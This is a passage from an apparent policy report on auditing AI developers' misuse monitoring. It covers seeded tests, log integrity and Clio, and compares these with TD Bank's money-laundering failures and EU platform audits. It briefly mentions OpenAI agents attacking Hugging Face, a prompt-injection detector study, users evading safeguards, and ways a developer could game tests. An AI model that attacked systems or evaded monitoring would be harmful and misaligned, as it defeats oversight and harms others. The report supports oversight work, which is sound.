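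She also needs to know whether a developer counts flagged cases as caught. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a detector on a different task, finding hidden instructions that could hijack an AI system. The detector could allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. In the same run, its recall was 94.77 per cent if referrals counted as detections and 0.80 per cent if they did not. Even the higher figure is weak evidence, because the detector referred 68.5 per cent of all traffic. If Northmoor counted every flagged case as caught, flags that no analyst ever read would improve its score.

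A comparison in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring recall on real traffic. An AI model rated a random sample of conversations with Claude by how concerning they were, and the paper compared these ratings with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had flagged 60 per cent of conversations in a group about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction, and 31 per cent in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

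Neither figure is a true recall rate, because the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct and some of these conversations may have been acceptable. But a reviewer could use the same method at Northmoor by running a second detector over the traffic and reading a sample of the conversations on which the two detectors disagreed. She would still miss any misuse that neither detector recognised.

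### Replaying known misuse

In a replay, the reviewer runs past cases of misuse through the current classifiers. This is quick, and Northmoor could repeat it after every software update to check that an improvement in one area hadn't made another worse.

The value of a replay depends on where the cases come from. Northmoor's own 150 confirmed cases would probably give a nearly perfect score, because its classifiers have already caught them once. Cases reported by victims, security firms or the police are much more informative. If the reviewer collects 40 of these and the classifiers flag 22 (55 per cent), the true rate for such cases is probably between 40 and 70 per cent. But these cases aren't a random sample of all misuse, because outsiders mostly notice attacks that succeed.

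A developer may already have used these cases to train its classifiers, which would make the result look better than it should. The reviewer could avoid this by keeping some cases secret from the people who build the classifiers.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI ran what it called "retrospective testing" and concluded that the safeguards it then used in production would have prevented the incident. This result is useful, but the company tested its own safeguards against a single incident after learning how it had unfolded. A reviewer would want to repeat the test and try variations on the attack.

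Replays also don't test the people who review flags. A classifier may flag an old case within a second, but a replay can't show whether an analyst would have read that flag on a Sunday.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the reviewer plants an authorised example of misuse and records whether the monitoring detects it and how quickly. Northmoor's senior management agrees to the tests, but the analysts on duty don't know which cases are planted. The agreement should limit what the reviewer may send and name someone who can step in before an analyst reports a planted case to the police. The planted requests should resemble misuse without producing anything dangerous if the model answers them.

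For each test, she notes when she sent the request. She then checks whether the classifier flagged it, whether an analyst reviewed it within 24 hours and reached the right decision, and whether Northmoor suspended the account within four hours of confirming misuse. She knows how many cases she planted, so she can count how many Northmoor missed. She couldn't do this with real misuse, because nobody knows how much there is. She also doesn't have to read any customer's conversations.

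If Northmoor catches all 300 of her tests, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of similar cases. This holds only if the tests represent the kind of misuse she wants to measure and differ from one another, because sending the same request 300 times would show little more than sending it once.

Seeded tests could also have revealed the nine-day gap. If the reviewer had spread 300 tests evenly over the quarter and sent half through the API, about 15 would have gone through the API during those nine days, and the classifiers would have missed them all. Even if the classifiers had caught the other 285, for an overall score of 95 per cent, the dates of the misses would have mattered more than the score. All 15 would have come through the API within the same nine days, so she would have looked for a fault there.

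Seeded tests, which plant misuse to see whether monitoring catches it, rely on surprise. Under the PCAOB standard, financial auditors should also make their tests unpredictable by varying them from year to year. If the AI Office ran seeded tests during an evaluation, it would have to leave logging on.

### What seeded tests can miss

If each seeded test used only one account, Northmoor could catch all 300 and still have a recall of 15 per cent. Its classifiers are good at spotting a harmful request in one conversation, but the 850 cases they missed were each spread over several accounts, so the reviewer would not see this weakness in the test results.

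She could plant a pattern across many accounts, but each test might take weeks. If she had time for ten and Northmoor caught them all, she could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 26 per cent of such patterns.

The reviewer also can't plant a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of. She can ask people with different expertise to write the tests and update them when victims report something new, but the results will always be a better guide to familiar misuse than to unfamiliar misuse.

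A developer could also improve its score without improving its monitoring. It could put extra analysts on duty during the tests, lower its classifiers' thresholds for a month, train the classifiers on last year's tests or learn to recognise the reviewer's accounts. Some of this might happen without dishonesty, since engineers naturally use past failures to improve a classifier.

The reviewer can make this harder by writing new tests each year and telling only a few executives the test dates. She should also compare thresholds, staffing and flag rates during the test period with those in the months before and after. If Northmoor normally flagged 10,000 conversations a month but flagged 25,000 in the month of the tests, she would want an explanation before trusting the score.

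### Can the reviewer trust the logs?

Even a seeded test isn't much use if Northmoor can change the record of when an analyst saw the flag. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes tamper-evident records, which make it possible to detect changed or deleted entries and gaps.

One common method is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a short code, called a hash, calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Northmoor could still rewrite the whole chain and recalculate every hash, so it should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company. The hash reveals nothing useful about customers' conversations, but the reviewer could later use it to check that nobody had rewritten the log.

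Several recent papers develop or recommend such systems for AI. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working prototype that puts records from a model's training, deployment and monitoring into one tamper-evident log, with an interface for auditors. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that creates a durable record of an individual policy decision, such as whether to allow a request. The paper offers this record as local evidence and does not claim that it proves a company complies with the law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs for AI agents.

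But a log can be tamper-evident and still incomplete. During the nine days, API requests never reached Northmoor's classifiers, so the classifiers' log would have no entries for them. Every hash would match because nobody had deleted anything. The reviewer would need a separate count of requests to compare with the log. Billing records could provide one, since Northmoor charges customers for each request.

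*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious check, in which AI chips produce receipts for the work they do. Some receipts could show that a model had run under a particular kind of automated oversight. If the receipts also added up to the full capacity of a data centre, an auditor would know that the company hadn't left anything out. This would be strong evidence that monitoring was operating, but a reviewer couldn't ask Northmoor for it today.

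A company may also be able to prove a fact about its records without showing them, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies this method to audits of AI systems and works through an example from financial risk. In principle, Northmoor could prove that its approved classifier had scored every request in a log without disclosing the requests or how the classifier works. It would still have to show that the log was complete and that the classifier worked well.

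### When the developer keeps no conversations

Most of these tests need stored conversations, and privacy rules often limit how long a developer keeps them. In 2025, Anthropic let consumers choose whether it could train on their conversations. According to Bitdefender's *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training*, the company would keep data for up to five years from those who agreed and for 30 days from those who declined. If Northmoor had a 30-day limit, a reviewer who arrived at the end of a quarter could not draw a random sample from the first two months. It would be better to draw a small sample every week and keep only that for her, under strict access rules. The daily counts contain no conversations, so Northmoor could keep them for years.

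Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately, so they may miss a risk that appears only across several interactions.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find such patterns without giving the company access to the conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. The data would stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI would store it encrypted with keys the customer holds.

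A reviewer couldn't sample these conversations or trace a case back to what the customer wrote, but seeded tests would still work. She could open an account on the same terms as the customer, keep her own copy of what she sent, and check whether the developer received a signal and acted on it.

### Finding patterns without reading everything

A reviewer can also look for misuse in summaries of many conversations. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, for this purpose. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, an AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few people and any that still reveal private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent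 accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

For safety investigations, Anthropic removes some of these protections so that a few authorised employees can trace a group back to individual accounts and read suspicious conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic used Clio to find a set of automated accounts that were generating keywords to manipulate search engines, though no single conversation broke its rules. Northmoor's classifiers miss this kind of pattern. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, Northmoor could analyse all 300 million conversations for about $146,000.

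However, the reviewer could not get a recall figure from Clio. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent and is not useful for finding a single extreme case. If only one customer asked for help with a biological weapon, those requests might never form a group large enough to notice.

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies that used the tool. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* says the teams saw only totals and descriptions of groups, never the conversations. The contracts allowed them to publish findings inconvenient for the company.

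A compliance reviewer would need more than Anthropic's pilot provided. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the pilot excluded business and API customers. Anthropic also removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups it reviewed because they described how users had got around its safeguards. Removing or editing them is sensible when the results will be public, but a compliance reviewer would most want to see those groups.

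Errors are also hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one even where there is none. A reviewer who counted misuse this way could greatly overstate it. She should let the model answer that it found nothing, then read a small sample of the conversations in a secure room to see how often it was right.

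How well such summaries protect customers is disputed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results, and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of invented medical conversations. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving more outsiders access makes such an attack more likely, and that the Imperial audit did not consider this kind of attacker. Northmoor could reduce the risk by showing the summaries only to the reviewer, under the same rules that apply to the conversations.

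## What has independent checking achieved in banking and on online platforms?

Governments told banks and online platforms to watch their own customers before they told AI developers to. American banks must look for money laundering, and the largest online platforms in the EU must reduce the harm people do through their services. Both must also undergo regular independent checks. The banks' record is easier to judge because, when a bank pleads guilty, prosecutors publish a detailed account of what went wrong.

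### What American banks have to do

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires every bank to run a programme against money laundering. The programme must include written policies and controls, a compliance officer, trained staff, a process for understanding customers, and independent testing of the whole programme. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, describes these duties in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which penalised TD Bank for neglecting them.

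Banks' monitoring works much like an AI developer's. Software checks transactions against rules, which banks call scenarios, such as one that flags unusually large cash deposits. A match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, normally within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify one. The bank files a separate report for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious.

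A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, so it can break the law by overlooking obvious signs. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for developers.

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another part of the Treasury, also visit national banks regularly. TD Bank thus had its own monitoring, an internal audit department that tested the programme, and government examiners who checked both.

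### How TD Bank stopped watching most of its transactions

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate reports and run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). As part of the plea, TD admitted the facts in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*.

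From about 2011, TD Bank's monitoring software excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques, and transfers between TD's own accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went unmonitored, or 92 per cent of the bank's transactions by number and 74 per cent by value. Some of these transactions were low-risk, but three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

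The main reason was that executives expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year, a policy TD called the "flat cost paradigm". From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new scenarios and removed at least nine. One scenario for large cash deposits by businesses went offline in 2011 for what should have been a short recalibration and stayed off for more than a decade.

TD also monitored Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in a way that could hardly have worked. In 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which produced an alert only if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But Zelle customers could send no more than $10,000 in 30 days, so the activity needed to trigger an alert was practically impossible.

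In July 2021, TD executives told OCC examiners that the bank did "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was true in a narrow sense, but according to FinCEN, TD expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month, while its customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions between 2017 and 2023. An examiner who asked for the number of alerts would have had good reason to doubt the executives' account.

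### What auditors and examiners noticed

The checks did find serious problems. In 2013 the OCC told TD that it needed procedures for developing new scenarios when risks changed. In 2018 it linked nearly all the programme's outstanding problems to delayed technology projects. That year, internal auditors found that TD was using an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020 they found that the bank still had no procedure for introducing new scenarios, seven years after the OCC raised the issue. The finding remained open a year later, although the bank's boards knew about it.

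TD also put off examiners with promises. The OCC had instructed it in 2015 to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers. TD's managers said in the 2017, 2018 and 2019 examinations that new scenarios were in development, but the bank never used them, partly because of the cost.

The auditors did worse at finding out what the software covered. A 2017 internal assessment correctly reported that nobody was monitoring domestic electronic transfers. Later assessments wrongly reported that the software covered electronic transfers, because it did cover the small share that went abroad. According to FinCEN, TD never compared its list of transaction types with what the software received, and its auditors never properly tested the assessments. When the auditors reviewed how TD assessed its risks, they checked only whether controls existed, not whether staff used them. TD neither admits nor denies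 the findings that appear only in FinCEN's order.

People below the top level knew about the gap. Employees proposed monitoring domestic transfers in 2012, but an executive refused. Another employee raised the issue in 2019 and 2020. An auditor might have learned of the gap quickly by interviewing the staff who handled alerts.

Interviews with executives or committee minutes could have misled a reviewer. In 2018, a senior compliance manager told an oversight committee that TD examined activity just below each scenario's threshold to see what it was missing. For an AI developer, the equivalent is reading conversations that scored slightly too low for a classifier to flag. But TD's staff had effectively stopped this testing by then, and from 2018 to 2022 they tested only one of about 40 scenarios.

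### What finally exposed the gap

TD's managers learned the size of the gap when they began replacing the software. In summer 2023, an outside consultant warned them that the new system would produce far more alerts, partly because it would cover more transactions. Over a test period of five and a half months, it would have monitored about $1 trillion more in wire transfers than the old one.

At least four presentations to executives compared the two systems over the following months. FinCEN found that the executives neither told regulators nor introduced temporary controls. TD began to deal with the gap only after one of its regulators learned of it. The order doesn't name the regulator or explain how it found out, so the case isn't clear evidence that routine examinations find such gaps, even late.

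Police exposed much of the laundering. According to the Justice Department, a network posing as a jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through TD over 13 months before the bank filed its first suspicious activity report on the network, and TD filed that report only after law enforcement alerted it. TD learned that five employees were helping another network only when police arrested one of them in October 2023.

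The TD case shows how independent testing can fail, but not how often it does, so it would be unfair to judge all independent testing by it. If an auditor finds a gap in the first month and the bank closes it, nobody pleads guilty and the public never hears about it.

TD wasn't unique. In October 2026, American authorities penalised Bank of America more than $1.21 billion for breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) describes how the bank's own validation reports had repeatedly flagged faulty settings and suspicious activity below its thresholds. In 2021, managers adjusted the system to reduce the number of cases. Acting on the reports was expensive. When the bank eventually lowered its thresholds, it estimated that it would need about 750 more staff.

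### The penalties and the monitor

The Justice Department announced that TD's combined penalties came to about $3 billion. The criminal part depended on an unusual rule that lets the government fine a bank up to $500,000 for each day without a working programme. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*, Monaco said the department had never before sought the daily maximum.

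At $500,000 a day, the period from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, about 3,590 days, comes to almost $1.8 billion. A 20 per cent reduction for partial cooperation brings this close to the $1.43 billion fine that TD paid. TD also had to forfeit $452 million. SB 53, by contrast, has no rule for counting a failure that lasts for years.

The OCC also restricted the bank's growth, a penalty that TD can't end just by paying a fine. A federal judge in New York has since allowed most of an investors' lawsuit to proceed, ruling that TD and some executives made statements that may have downplayed the problems (Price, 2026, *TD Bank Must Face Bulk Of Investors' AML Penalties Suit*).

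TD must pay for outside monitors, for three years under the plea agreement and four under FinCEN's order. FinCEN's rules for choosing one are stricter than those for auditors in Illinois. TD proposes at least three candidates, and FinCEN picks one or rejects them all. Candidates must certify that they have no relationship with the bank and haven't worked for it in the past two years. TD can't hire the monitor's firm, or discuss doing so, until two years after the work ends. The company pays but has little influence over who gets the job. This arrangement would suit reviews of AI developers too, although FinCEN imposed it only after TD had broken the law.

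A separate consultant is reviewing transactions since 2018, including those that TD's software ignored, and must report by April 2027. TD then has to file the suspicious activity reports it missed. This may let FinCEN roughly measure recall by comparing what TD reported at the time with what it should have reported.

HeadTopics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts* reports that TD spent $561 million on fixing the programme in 2026 and expects to spend at least another $350 million in 2027.

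### Too many reports and too few alerts

Penalties for missed reports can make banks report too much. For a wilful failure to report a suspicious transaction, FinCEN can impose a penalty of up to $69,733, or up to $278,937 if the transaction was large enough. If a report costs $500 in analyst time, filing it is cheaper than not filing when the chance of a $69,733 penalty is above 0.7 per cent. Since an unnecessary report carries no such penalty, a cautious bank will report many customers it believes are innocent. This is called defensive reporting, and it gives investigators more reports to read, of which a smaller share are useful.

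TD's history shows that a bank can file many reports of little use without anyone thinking about what they mean. It filed nearly 2,000 cash reports on one supposed travel agency, covering more than $85 million, without reporting any of the cash activity as suspicious. It also left the name of the man making the deposits off more than 500 cash reports. Cash reports are mandatory, so these filings aren't evidence of defensive reporting.

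The incentive to over-report also applies only after a bank's software raises an alert. Before that, the bank saves money by having fewer alerts. When TD's staff calculated that an updated list of high-risk countries would increase certain alerts by more than 250 per cent, they recommended changing another setting to bring the number back down. A bank could therefore report nearly everything its software flags and still miss most of the laundering.

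An AI law that fined developers for each dangerous user they failed to report would probably lead them to send the police many harmless conversations with novelists and chemistry students. It would probably also give developers a reason to make their classifiers less sensitive.

FinCEN wants banks to concentrate on their biggest risks. In April 2026, it proposed treating failures in the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme separately from failures in its daily operation (FinCEN, 2026). Independent testing would remain compulsory. But testers shouldn't substitute their own judgement for the bank's risk-based decisions about design, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions, according to its summary of the changes.

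Under the limit on testers, an auditor might have hesitated to criticise TD for leaving out domestic transfers, because that was a design decision. But the auditor could still have pointed out that TD found no record of any risk analysis behind it. A reviewer of an AI developer could do the same. She may have no authority to say that Northmoor should screen traffic through cloud companies, but she can ask for the analysis behind its decision not to.

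### Annual audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections and children. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These terms are about as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the Code of Practice.

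Article 37 requires each platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand relevant data, enter the company's premises and question its staff. An auditor is ineligible if it has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

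The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who can't examine something or reach an opinion has to explain why. This rule is useful for vague duties because it discourages auditors from treating a lack of evidence as a pass. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to say how it will make them or justify not doing so.

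Article 42 then requires the platform to publish its risk assessment, the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit. The platform can remove confidential information from the public versions but must send the full versions to the regulators. A platform that ignored an auditor's recommendation would therefore have to justify this publicly within months, whereas a finding at TD could stay open for years with only the bank and its examiners knowing about it.

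The first fine under the Act is weak evidence of whether these audits work. The European Commission opened its investigation of the social network X in December 2023, before any platform had published an annual audit. Two years later it fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its blue check marks, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. Outsiders could observe much of this for themselves. When it imposed the fine, the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content, which is closer to misuse monitoring.

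The Act also requires platforms to publish figures on the content they remove and the accuracy of their automated tools, and to send the reasons for their decisions to a public database. Like AI companies' threat reports, these records cover only what the platforms caught.

Researchers can partly make up for this on a social network by searching public posts for illegal content, reporting what they find and counting how much stays online. They can't do the same with private conversations on an AI service.

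### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Bank regulators have several advantages over AI regulators. Bank examiners have decades of experience and work inside the banks, whereas the AI Office has no stated power to inspect a model developer's premises. Banks have to know who their customers are, while an AI customer may have given little more than an email address. Bank transactions also leave records, so police who arrest a launderer can usually find out which banks he used. A criminal who asked a chatbot for advice may never mention it, and investigators may not think to check.

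The largest difference is that banks know what they have to report. They must report cash deposits over $10,000 but normally not smaller ones. Suspicious activity is harder to define, but banks and examiners have had years to agree on common signs. No such agreement exists for AI misuse, so an auditor could check whether Northmoor reviewed a flag on time but would have no settled standard for whether it should have reported the customer.

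TD's biggest failure was that its software never received most of the transactions. Anyone could have found this without deciding what was suspicious, by comparing the number of transactions with the number screened. The same comparison would reveal Northmoor's nine-day gap, and it needs no definition of misuse. Reviews of AI developers may still do even worse than TD's auditors at judging individual conversations, because the auditors had clearer rules and more experience.

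A reviewer could also ask Northmoor for a list of every problem that earlier checks had found, with the dates each was found and fixed. Such a list from TD would have shown the same weakness in 2013 and 2020. The reviewer should confirm the fixes herself, since TD told examiners for three years that its new scenarios were on the way.

Bank of America's case suggests that regulators could also request the share of cases that started with a tip from outside. Legal 500 advises banks to treat a high share as a warning that their monitoring has gaps. If 60 of Northmoor's 150 confirmed cases had started with a call from a victim or the police, its classifiers would have missed at least 40 per cent of the misuse it knew about. A low share would be less reassuring at an AI developer than at a bank, where police can trace the money.

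The review of TD's old transactions would be harder to copy at an AI developer. It is possible only because the bank still has records from 2018, whereas a developer may delete conversations within weeks.
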